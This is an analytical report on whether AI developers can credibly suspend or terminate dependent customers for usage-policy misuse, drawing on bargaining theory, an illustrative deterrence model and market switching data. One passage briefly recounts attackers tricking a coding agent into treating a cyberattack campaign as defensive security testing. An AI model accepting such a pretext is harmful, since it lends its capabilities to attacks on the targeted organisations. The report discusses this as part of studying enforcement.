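# How customer dependence affects an AI developer's ability to cut off access over misuse

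## What it means to cut off a customer, and what makes a customer dependent

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. They publish usage policies that set out what customers may not do with a model, and they reserve the right to slow, restrict or end the access of anyone who breaks them. Enforcing these policies against a hobbyist costs the company almost nothing, but enforcing them against a bank, a hospital group or an army that has built its daily work around the model is harder. If a developer finds that one of its largest customers is breaking the usage policy, can it stop serving that customer?

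Whether a developer can cut off a customer matters even before anyone breaks a rule, because a usage policy works partly by deterrence. The threat of a cutoff is credible when the customer expects the developer to carry it out because doing so would be worth the consequences. A customer that is sure the developer would find a cutoff too damaging has much less reason to obey the policy.

The developer is the company that trains the model and sets the usage policy, whether or not it serves the customer directly. The customer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. There is often an intermediary between them, meaning a cloud reseller or a systems integrator. One example is Palantir, which supplies armed forces with software for intelligence analysis. "Our products are integrated with Anthropic," its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in a television interview covered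 in Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who reach its model Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and to the end users of products that include Claude. But Anthropic may not be able to act everywhere its policy applies. In an air-gapped deployment, for example, the model runs on a customer's network that has no connection to the developer.

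### From a warning to a withdrawal

A developer has several responses to misuse, and most of them stop well short of ending the relationship.

| Response | What the developer does | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the customer that a use breaks the policy | Everything |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests or the volume of text | The full model, at lower volume |
| Blocked capability | Filters certain outputs or removes a tool | The rest of the model |
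| Scoped suspension | Reversibly stops the workload, unit or capability involved in the misuse | All other uses |
| Full suspension | Reversibly stops all access | Nothing, until the developer restores access |
| Termination | Ends access permanently | Nothing, except during any wind-down |
| Withdrawal of a model | Takes the model away from every customer | The developer's other models |

Anthropic's written powers cover most of this range. If it suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Its systems also block some outputs in real time, though Anthropic does not treat a block alone as a sign of a breach. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and rated rate limits and suspension as controls already in commercial use, although the providers' documented suspension procedures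 were incomplete.

The table is ordered by how much the developer formally takes away, which may not match how much each measure harms a particular customer. In May 2026, by Ansari's account, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on Tier 4 4,000. A company moved from Tier 4 to the lowest paid tier would still have access, but its limit would be one eightieth of what it was. This would effectively suspend a busy call centre.

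A termination can also take effect slowly, through a wind-down in which the customer keeps limited access for a fixed period while it moves to something else. When the US Defense Department decided in March 2026 to remove Claude from its networks, it allowed six months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). In that case the customer was the one leaving. If a developer grants six months to a customer it is expelling for misuse, the misuse can continue throughout that period unless the remaining access excludes it.

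O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that developers should prepare intermediate steps, short of a full cutoff, in advance, because customers come to rely on a model and finer-grained restrictions make it easier to act early. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except emergency services and energy companies it had listed beforehand.

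Withdrawing a model differs from cutting off a customer because it singles nobody out. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models running. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The order lasted until 30 June, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

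Customers lost Fable 5 whether or not they had broken any rules, and all of them could fall back on an older Anthropic model. A customer that Anthropic terminates loses access to all Anthropic models while its competitors keep their access. Termination is therefore harsher for that customer, even though a withdrawal affects far more people.

By the end of 2025, developers had promised little about withdrawing models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared twelve companies' safety plans, found that OpenAI committed to halting development at critical danger thresholds but did not address models already in use. Anthropic mentioned withdrawing a model as a last resort. Earlier withdrawals were easier. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that few products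 relied on either, and worried that companies would become less willing to pull models once other firms had built on them.

### Four sources of dependence

Dependence is how much a customer, and those it serves, would lose if access stopped before a substitute was working. It differs from switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving to another model. A hospital that could change models in three weeks for a modest fee would still be highly dependent if it could not go three weeks without one.

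Some dependence is technical, because engineers write prompts (standing instructions to the model), connect tools and build tests around one model's behaviour. Verint, which sells software for call centres, had to undo some of this work when Claude 3 Haiku, the model behind a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month, neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint started with eleven candidates that had passed its internal vetting. It rejected two OpenAI models because they could not consistently produce the output format the product required, and others because of their accuracy or speed. Verint chose two replacements, one for most of the work and one for jobs that involve files.

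Verint's old prompt carried over surprisingly well, and the company expected the new models to be cheaper and at least as good, so most of the burden seems to have been testing. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also suggests that losses are modest. It tested each of eleven models with prompts optimised for the others, and accuracy on a language-reasoning test fell by 1.4% on average. But Verint had notice, and it goes through such a migration about once a year as providers retire old models. A suspended customer would have to do the same work with its product already down.

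Operational dependence means that work stops or slows badly without the model. After the order to remove Claude, one Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. The job was bigger for Palantir, whose Maven system provides armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and a source in the Air Force Times report said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

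A customer can fall back on manual work only if somebody still knows how to do it. Where nobody does, the dependence is organisational. The evidence on whether professionals lose old skills when they use AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI detection came into routine use and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period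 with AI and found no significant loss of skill afterwards.

People who never learned the manual method may be the larger problem. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a randomised study of 52 software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without. One quiz is weak evidence about a whole career, but a company whose new hires learn the work with AI could, after several years, have few staff who have ever done the job unaided.

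A customer can be legally dependent on a developer even when it has a working substitute ready, because it may not yet have permission to use it. Software on classified or military networks needs certification, and Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Defense Department's deadline for removing Claude was six months.

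### The customer's exit and the developer's exit

All of this makes it harder for the customer to move to another supplier. Whether a threat of suspension is believable depends on the developer's exit option, meaning its practical ability to stop serving a customer with losses it is willing to accept. The customer's ability to leave matters because it affects how large those losses would be.

Cutting off a customer that can switch providers overnight harms almost nobody, so the developer can readily do it, but the customer has little to fear. A customer that needs a year to switch has much more to fear, but the developer may not dare to act. A cut-off would also harm the customer's patients or account holders, and to some extent the developer itself. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to reputation, lost revenue and legal claims among the harms to the developer, and note that in certain industries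 a shutdown could lead to deaths. They expected developers to face more pressure not to cut off access, from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators, as models spread to more users and more sensitive work.

Design can reduce some of the harm that a cutoff causes. Anthropic requires that equipment capable of high-risk physical actions stop or stay in a safe state when it loses its connection to Claude. The rule presumably exists for accidents and outages, but it also makes a deliberate suspension less dangerous.

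### Three kinds of misuser

An anonymous bad actor is the easiest customer to cut off. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored team. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators had tricked the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. Banning an account like that would interrupt no legitimate business. Consumer terms would not protect the account either. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six AI services for *Terms of (Ab)Use* and found that none of them guaranteed the service would be available.

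The difficulty with such actors is finding them and then keeping them from coming back under another name. Ansari judged thirteen of twenty technical controls adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against one with the resources of an intelligence service.

A firm with one abusive workload among many legitimate ones is easy to find but hard to cut off without disrupting its legitimate work. For example, if an insurer processes thousands of honest claims through Claude while one department uses it to score people's trustworthiness without their knowledge, which Anthropic's policy prohibits, a full suspension would stop the honest claims too. Some providers can already suspend a single workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, but this only helps if the offending department has its own workspace. If all the insurer's traffic arrives through one account, or through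 an intermediary that pools many clients, the developer is in the position Anthropic was in that June, unable to separate the users it has to exclude from everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues observed that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use those customers' applications, and that reaching the latter may take identity checks and data-sharing.

A state may deny that its use is misuse, and it can retaliate in ways that no insurer can. Anthropic demanded that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Bloomberg reported that the US government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and barring it from government contracts. Detecting the use would not settle such a dispute, and there may be no agreed rule to enforce, since Anthropic's own policy allows it to negotiate different restrictions with certain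 government customers.

If the state runs the model on systems it controls, it can also stop cooperating with the developer's safeguards. Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty controls inadequate against such an operator, and none adequate. Those ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they concern a state that evades controls. A government that argues its case openly might instead leave every control in place and rely on its legal powers.

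## What bargaining theory predicts

Two bodies of theory lead to opposite conclusions about whether a customer's dependence helps a developer enforce its usage policy. One focuses on how much the customer would lose in a cutoff, and the other on how reluctant the developer would be to carry it out. Both were mostly developed for other subjects (courtship, trade wars, nuclear deterrence, printing presses), so their results apply to AI only where the situations match.

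### Why dependence should strengthen the threat

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. So a developer has a lot of power over a hospital group that schedules its operating theatres with Claude and can't replace it quickly, and very little over one that uses Claude to tidy up emails.

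The customer's power over the developer likewise equals the developer's dependence on the customer. If both sides depend heavily on each other, their power doesn't cancel out, because each can still make the other do things it would rather not. The side that depends less has the advantage. Emerson expected the weaker party to try to reduce the imbalance by wanting what the other side provides less, finding other sources, making itself more valuable to the stronger party, or joining with others in the same position. An AI customer could keep the AI model out of essential work, hold a second model in reserve, become the developer's flagship client, or negotiate as part of an industry group.

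The economist Albert Hirschman reached a similar conclusion about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He was responding to Germany's use of trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats the book as the start of the modern study of economic coercion. Hirschman reasoned that a country comes to depend on its trading partners when it concentrates its trade on a few of them. He devised an index of this concentration, which economists now mostly use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The standard version adds up the squares of each partner's or firm's share. A customer that sends 90% of its AI work to one developer and 10% to another would score 0.82, and one that splits the work evenly would score 0.5. But an even split gives the customer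 little protection if neither developer's model can do the other's half of the work.

Clayton and colleagues put the dependence argument into an equation. They consider a country that buys many inputs from abroad, and ask how much it loses if a powerful country cuts off some of them:

loss = β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

The loss is the fall in the logarithm of the country's output. Ω is the share of its spending that goes to the inputs it would lose, σ measures how easily it can substitute one input for another, and β (between 0 and 1) measures how output responds when all inputs grow together. If β is 0.8 and the cutoff covers half of the country's spending, output falls by about 43% when σ is 2 and about 13% when σ is 5. If σ is 1 or less, losing any single input stops production.

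That last case matters for AI because spending can then be a very poor guide to dependence. A company that spends 1% of its budget on an AI model would lose less than 1% of its output when σ is 2 and β is 0.8, but it would stop working altogether if nothing else could do the model's job.

A threat can also cover several products at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a firm whose suppliers deliver before it pays them. The firm can keep the goods without paying, but a supplier it cheats will never serve it again. If each supplier acts alone, the firm weighs the gain from cheating one supplier against that supplier's future value. If two suppliers agree to leave together, the firm loses both by cheating either one. The paper proves that a dominant country never does worse by combining every threat it can.

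A threat to cut off access works only if the customer would lose less by complying than by being cut off, a limit economists call the target's participation constraint. A developer that threatened to withdraw its coding tools, chat product and programming interface over misuse of any one of them would give the customer more to lose, and so could enforce more burdensome rules.

### Why a dependent customer might ignore it

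In that account, a supplier refuses to serve a customer that cheats because it doesn't expect to be paid. But a customer that breaks a usage policy usually pays its bills. Anthropic would earn as much from an insurer's secret trustworthiness scoring as from its honest claims processing, and would lose money by cutting the insurer off. So a developer's willingness to cut off such a customer has to come from something other than concern about payment.

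Carrying out a threat often hurts the party that made it. As Clayton and colleagues note, a country that stops selling to a target has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, so it may be glad to make the threat but reluctant to go through with it. Once a customer has broken an AI developer's policy, the threat of a cutoff has already failed, and cutting off access won't undo the breach. A customer that foresees this may conclude that the developer will prefer a quiet settlement.

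This argument is weaker for AI misuse than for many of the cases it was developed for, because the misuse is often still going on. If a developer discovers that its model is helping to run an unlawful surveillance programme, it gains directly from a cutoff by ending that help, even if the cutoff deters no one. This gain is large for serious, continuing misuse and close to nothing for a breach that has already ended.

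Banking has the same problem with banks that are "too big to fail". If a bank's collapse would bring down other banks and wipe out ordinary savers, almost everyone will expect the government to rescue it, even though the government may say it will let reckless banks collapse. The bank can then take larger risks than it otherwise would. Similarly, a company that runs payments or emergency dispatch on one developer's model may come to expect that the developer won't cut it off, and so take more risks with the usage policies.

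A threat can still work even if carrying it out would hurt the one who makes it. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that how much a threat would hurt the threatener need not make a critical difference, provided the target believes it. Pedestrians step into busy streets against the lights, and drivers stop for them, although the pedestrian would come off much worse in a collision. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the sender. A developer could therefore deter a customer by threatening a cutoff that would hurt the developer more than the customer, if it could convince the customer that it would go ahead.

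Relative losses matter more once a suspension has begun. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models trade coercion. In its model, the target's concession equals half the difference between its own losses during the crisis and the coercer's. If a suspension caused losses of 10 for a customer and 4 for the developer, the customer would concede something worth 3 to end it. If both were losing 10, the customer would concede nothing. The formula assumes that both sides are already suffering losses and want them to end, so it describes a negotiation over reinstatement better than a warning in a usage policy.

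The same model can include a social norm against giving in, which lets a country lose some of its supply before its leaders feel any pressure. For example, if supply fell from 100 to 70 and the public would tolerate a loss of 20, the pressure would be 10 rather than 30. An organisation that has practised working with less AI could hold out similarly, as could a government that regards conceding to a supplier as humiliating.

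In a related problem that contract economists call hold-up, one party invests in something worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms. Oliver Williamson called this "ex post small numbers opportunism" because a buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing a contract but few afterwards.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and the only other local publisher would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500 and the printer will still do better by staying. This cut transfers nearly $2,000 a day from the printer to the publisher, even though the publisher needs the press as much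 as before.

A developer that has built a special version of its model for a government, or reserved computing capacity for one company, is in the printer's position, because it would lose part of that investment if it cut the customer off. But Klein and colleagues point out that the printer can also threaten to remove the press. A newspaper without a press loses money immediately, so the threat is credible even if removal would be illegal and a court might forbid it. They suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. Hold-up theory therefore gives the advantage to whichever side has sunk less into the relationship and can wait longer.

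Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, economists who study switching costs, describe how firms offer bargains to attract new customers and then charge more once those customers find it expensive to leave. Raising a locked-in customer's price makes the developer money, so the customer has good reason to believe a threat to do it. A threat to cut off access is less credible because the developer would give up the profits that lock-in created. Evidence that developers can raise prices on dependent customers would therefore be weak evidence that they can cut them off.

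### An illustrative model

Both views can be right over different ranges of dependence. The following model is purely illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any data.

Let *d* be the customer's dependence, from 0 for a customer that would barely notice a cutoff to 1 for one that could not function without access. The customer loses 10*d* from a cutoff. If the developer finds misuse, it carries out the cutoff with probability 1 − *d*², which is close to 1 when dependence is low and falls to 0 when the customer is fully dependent. The expected penalty for a customer that has been caught is therefore 10*d*(1 − *d*²).

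Suppose also that the customer gains 1.5 from misuse and that the developer detects misuse half the time. The customer will obey only if the penalty it expects when caught is more than 3.

| Dependence (*d*) | Loss from a cutoff | Chance of a cutoff once caught | Expected penalty once caught | Expected penalty with 50% detection | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 96% | 1.92 | 0.96 | Yes |
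| 0.4 | 4.0 | 84% | 3.36 | 1.68 | No |
| 0.58 | 5.8 | 66% | 3.85 | 1.92 | No |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 51% | 3.57 | 1.79 | No |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 36% | 2.88 | 1.44 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 19% | 1.71 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The threat of a cutoff deters misuse only when dependence is between about *d* = 0.34 and *d* = 0.79. Below that range, the customer expects a cutoff but can tolerate it. Above it, a cutoff would hurt the customer badly, but the customer doesn't expect the developer to go through with it. The expected penalty peaks near *d* = 0.58, where the extra harm from a little more dependence exactly offsets the drop in the developer's willingness to act. If the developer always carried out its threat, it would deter misuse at every level of dependence above *d* = 0.3.

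This would give a customer planning to break the rules a reason to put the AI model into as many essential systems as possible. A customer at 0.7 that moved more of its work onto the model and reached 0.9 would cut its expected penalty by more than half, from 3.57 to 1.71. However, it would then suffer more from an ordinary outage or the withdrawal of a model.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by threatening to suspend only part of a customer's use. Suppose that both the customer's loss and the developer's reluctance shrink in proportion to the share suspended. Threatening to suspend 58% of a fully dependent customer's use then restores the peak penalty of 3.85, whereas threatening to suspend all of it achieves nothing. Any share between about 34% and 79% would deter the misuse in the example. For a customer at *d* = 0.8, the best share is 72%. Below *d* = 0.58, a full suspension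 is the best threat.

This contrasts with Clayton and colleagues' advice to combine every threat. Their result holds because the suppliers in their model would carry out the threat and refuse to serve a customer that cheats. If the developer may back down, a larger threat can deter less than a smaller one. The 58% figure also assumes that a customer's use divides into equal and separate portions. If everything else depends on the suspended part, as it might with a hospital's admissions system, a partial suspension could do almost as much damage as a full one. Developers would also need a technical way to suspend only the right part.

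The exact thresholds on this curve mean very little because they depend on the assumed equations. If the chance of a cutoff fell in a straight line, as 1 − *d*, the expected penalty would never exceed 2.5, and the customer would gain on balance from misuse at every level of dependence. If the customer's losses instead accelerated as dependence rose, as they do in the equation for countries, the penalty would peak at a higher level of dependence, about 0.7. In both variants the penalty still rises and then falls back to zero.

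The fall to zero depends on the much stronger assumption that a developer would never cut off a fully dependent customer. Such a customer has so much to lose that even a modest risk of being cut off will deter it. With a loss of 10 and a detection rate of one half, the threat works if the customer sees more than a 30% chance that the developer will act. So a developer can deter its most dependent customers without convincing them that it will certainly cut them off, as long as they aren't nearly sure that it won't.

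### What a cutoff costs the developer

The model represents all of the developer's reluctance with *d*². In practice, that reluctance has at least four sources, and dependence affects them differently.

The revenue a developer loses by cutting off a customer depends more on the size of the account than on how dependent the customer is. A three-person law firm may be unable to work without Claude and still pay Anthropic almost nothing. Dependence does make an account of a given size more valuable, because a locked-in customer stays longer and tolerates higher prices. But a developer that is short of computing capacity may be able to sell the capacity the customer was using to someone else, and would then lose much less than the full value of the contract.

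Legal liability grows more directly with dependence. A customer that sues over a wrongful suspension will claim for the business it lost while the AI model was unavailable, and a dependent customer loses more. A contract that caps damages would weaken this link. Even a developer with a good legal case might face an urgent court hearing if the customer could show that its operations were about to stop.

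Harm to third parties probably rises fastest, at least for customers that provide essential services. Patients and account holders have no say in whether a hospital or bank obeys a usage policy, and a developer would struggle to justify harming them to punish someone else. But the harm depends on what the customer does. A trading firm might depend completely on an AI model, and its failure might still harm few people beyond its owners and staff. The developer should find it easier to cut off the trading firm than an equally dependent ambulance service.

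Retaliation depends mainly on how powerful the customer is. A government can cancel contracts, open investigations or restrict a company's other business even if it barely uses the AI model. Dependence mostly affects the motive to retaliate, since a government about to lose something it needs has more reason to use those powers. A small company, however dependent, may be able to do little beyond suing and complaining publicly.

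How much the developer relies on the customer is separate from all of these variables. It is the other half of Emerson's theory, and it can vary independently of the customer's own dependence. A large bank could account for much of a young developer's income while keeping a rival's model ready to take over. The developer would then be the more dependent party. A developer may also need a prominent customer to attract others, or may have made the sort of specialised investment that the printer made.

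Suppose this reliance reduces the chance of a cutoff by a fifth at every level of dependence. The threat then works only when dependence is between 0.50 and 0.65, rather than between 0.34 and 0.79. If the reduction is more than about 22%, the expected penalty never reaches 3 and the threat fails at every level of dependence. A scoped suspension can't fully solve this, at least if the customer responds to any suspension by taking its whole account elsewhere. The developer would do better to find more customers, so that it relies less on this one.

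### Making a costly threat believable

The main reason to think the illustrative model is too pessimistic is that a developer deals with many customers over many years. As Clayton and colleagues explain, a threat that makes no sense in a single encounter can make sense if other targets are watching. Suppose a cutoff would reduce the developer's payoff by 6, and each additional customer that started breaking the policy would reduce it by 0.5. The cutoff is then worthwhile if it deters more than twelve other customers from breaking the policy.

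If concern for its reputation halved the chance that the developer would back down, a caught customer would face a cutoff with probability 1 − *d*²/2. The threat would then deter misuse from about *d* = 0.32 up to full dependence. A fully dependent customer who was caught would face a 50% chance of a cutoff, well above the 30% needed to deter the misuse.

Reputation helps only if other customers find out what happened and understand why, so they learn nothing from a breach the developer settles confidentially. If the developer cuts off a customer publicly, others may see it as enforcing its rules, or they may worry that it might switch off their own systems in a dispute. They will probably see a cutoff over a clear and serious violation as enforcement. If the rule was vague or the evidence was secret, they are more likely to worry about their own access, and the developer would lose business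 from customers that had no intention of misusing anything.

Such customers also prepare before any cutoff. Clayton and colleagues find that when buyers expect threats to cut supply, they shift production towards inputs they control, and Klein and colleagues describe firms paying for standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money. Customers of a developer known for enforcing its policy may therefore become less dependent on it over time, which would make a cutoff easier to carry out but weaker as a punishment.

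Slantchev lists three ways to gain credibility: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A developer could reduce its freedom through a binding commitment to suspend access automatically when an independent assessor confirms a breach. In the illustrative model, a fully automatic cutoff would raise the chance of action to 100% and remove the upper limit on deterrence.

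An automatic cutoff rule has serious problems. The developer may be able to override it, so a sceptical customer would want to know who else controls it. The trigger also has to be precise, because after a breach both sides may want to interpret the rules so that no breach occurred. Finally, the rule will sometimes cut off a customer by mistake. That might be tolerable for a marketing company, but a developer should be very reluctant to let an automatic process disconnect a hospital.

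Changing payoffs looks more promising to the extent that it replaces the cutoff with a penalty the developer would be willing to impose. Klein and colleagues mention bonding, in which a party puts up money that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the example, a customer bond worth more than 3 would deter the misuse at any level of dependence, even if the chance of detection were only one half. The developer would have little reason to hesitate, since collecting the bond needn't interrupt anyone's service. But it would have a reason to claim breaches that didn't happen, so someone else should decide when the customer forfeits the money. A bond also can't stop misuse that is still going on, and a government may refuse to post one.

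Klein and colleagues also note that firms often enforce agreements by threatening to withdraw future business. An AI developer could keep a customer's current systems running but refuse to sell it the next model or more capacity. Patients and account holders would lose nothing they already had, while the customer would fall behind its competitors. The threat would deter a customer that wants the best model, but would have very little effect on one that is satisfied with its current systems.

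Manipulating risk means letting a dispute become gradually more dangerous for both sides. A developer might impose small rate limits that tighten each week. Each step does the developer little harm, and the customer can end the process by complying, but the chance that something important breaks keeps growing. Threats of small early steps are also more credible than a threat of one large step, and carrying out the first few gives the customer evidence that the developer will carry out the rest. For services where a failure could injure people, the developer would have to limit this tactic to workloads that can safely slow down.

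Making it easier for a customer to switch can raise or lower the expected penalty for misuse. In the illustrative model, a tested substitute that lowers a customer's dependence *d* from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the expected penalty from 1.71 to 3.84, because the developer becomes much more willing to act. Lowering *d* further to 0.2 halves the penalty to 1.92. So developers should want their most dependent customers to have alternatives, but only up to a point. A cutoff that no longer deters the customer still stops the developer's model from contributing to the misuse, though the customer may continue with a competitor's model.

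The best arrangements reduce the harm that makes a developer hesitate to cut off access, while reducing the customer's own loss by less, if at all. For instance, a hospital group might have to keep a manual procedure for urgent cases. A cutoff would still disrupt its billing and planned appointments at great expense, but would be much less likely to endanger a patient. If this halved the chance that the developer would back down and left the hospital group's loss unchanged, the expected penalty at *d* = 0.9 would rise from 1.71 to about 5.4. Making the same customer easier to replace would raise it to only 3.84.

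## Measurements of dependence: switching data and sudden losses of access

The illustrative model's results depend on how dependent a customer is, but nobody can look that number up for a real company. Researchers can observe how readily customers switch models when they have a choice, and what happens to people's work when a model suddenly becomes unavailable. Neither observation measures dependence directly, but each narrows the range of plausible values.

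### How often customers change models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on switching. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The Azure data cover each firm's use of each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

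The share of the Azure firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models in June 2025 sent more than 90% of their usage to one of them, so fewer than 25% of all the Azure firms sent 10% or more of their usage to other models. Demirer and colleagues think most firms with several models were experimenting, although a substantial share used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

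These figures could overstate or understate how many firms had a real alternative. The only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm could use three models and still lose all of them if OpenAI suspended it. But a firm that also used Claude through Amazon's cloud might look like a single-model customer in the Azure data. The data also stop before Azure began to offer Anthropic's models. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft and one works partly for Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

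OpenRouter's customers seem to change models much faster. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 handled about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's reached just over 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover among the leading models and developers in the journal version of the paper, published in 2026.

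Large changes in market share don't necessarily mean that customers switch developers easily, because shares can change a lot without anyone switching. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that daily usage grew from around 50 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A developer with half of the traffic in January could have kept all of it and still had only about a tenth of the total in April.

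Changes in usage around individual releases are more informative. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly reducing usage of other models. So customers adopt new models within weeks, but many of Anthropic's customers seem to stay with Anthropic when they switch.

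Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its users even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per token and scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude scored 60.4%. Fradkin suggested that benchmarks might miss some of Claude's strengths, that customers might trust the brand, or that some coding tools might work better with Claude. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own analysis of 100 trillion tokens, also found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, so it benefits when they want many different models.

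Usage data doesn't distinguish customers who stay because they like Claude's answers from those who stay because they have built their tools around it, but the difference matters a lot if Anthropic suspends them. The first group would lose some quality but could be working again quickly, while the second would have to rebuild its tools first.

OpenRouter's customers are probably also less dependent than most AI customers. They chose a service that makes switching easy, and nearly half of their recent usage was for programming. A bank that signed directly with one developer and spent a year getting the model approved wouldn't appear in the data.

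Much of the other evidence on business customers comes from surveys by companies with a financial interest in the results. Demirer and colleagues list surveys by two venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, and by Kong, which sells software for managing the traffic between applications. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Kong benefits if companies believe they should spread their work over several models. Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. That estimate may be roughly right, but it would be a poor guide to how easily those businesses could leave.

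Direct measurements of how hard it is to switch are much scarcer than usage data, and published figures for engineering hours are especially hard to find. Verint's planned migration and the prompt-transfer experiment described earlier both suggest that switching causes modest losses.

Small losses could matter much more for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller. Even so, a company that moves its agents to a new model will probably have to do more than adjust a few prompts.

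### When a second model is a real backup

A customer that uses several models can't necessarily keep working when it loses one.

| What the customer has | What still works if a developer suspends all its access |
|---|---|
| One model, through two clouds | Probably nothing, because the developer's policy applies on both |
| Two models from the same developer | Nothing |
| A rival's model that engineers have tried out | Nothing at first, because the customer still has to adapt prompts, get approvals and buy capacity |
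| A rival's model that already does some live work | That work, and more as capacity allows |
| A rival's model that takes over in regular drills | Most of the work, perhaps at lower quality |

Rate limits could hinder a customer's switch to another model even if every prompt worked perfectly there. A customer that sends 95% of its requests to Claude and 5% to a GPT model would need twenty times its usual GPT capacity if Anthropic suspended its access. With an 85–15 split, it would need nearly seven times as much.

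Some apps already use several models. In Fradkin's data, these included the coding apps Cline and Roo Code and the chat apps SillyTavern and Shapes Inc. The companies behind them could probably survive a suspension by any one AI developer. Their users might find it harder, since an app's mix of models may come partly from people who each have a favourite and have adjusted their work to it. OpenRouter also lets app developers name a fallback model that takes over automatically under conditions they choose, though an untested fallback may still fail when they need it.

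An open-source model can be a more reliable backup because any company with enough computing power can run it. In late 2025, 14 such models were each available from at least ten companies, according to Demirer and colleagues, and open-source models cost around 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic that December. Many customers apparently think they would lose something by relying on them.

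### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Sudden losses of access show more directly what people can do without. In an early example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month.

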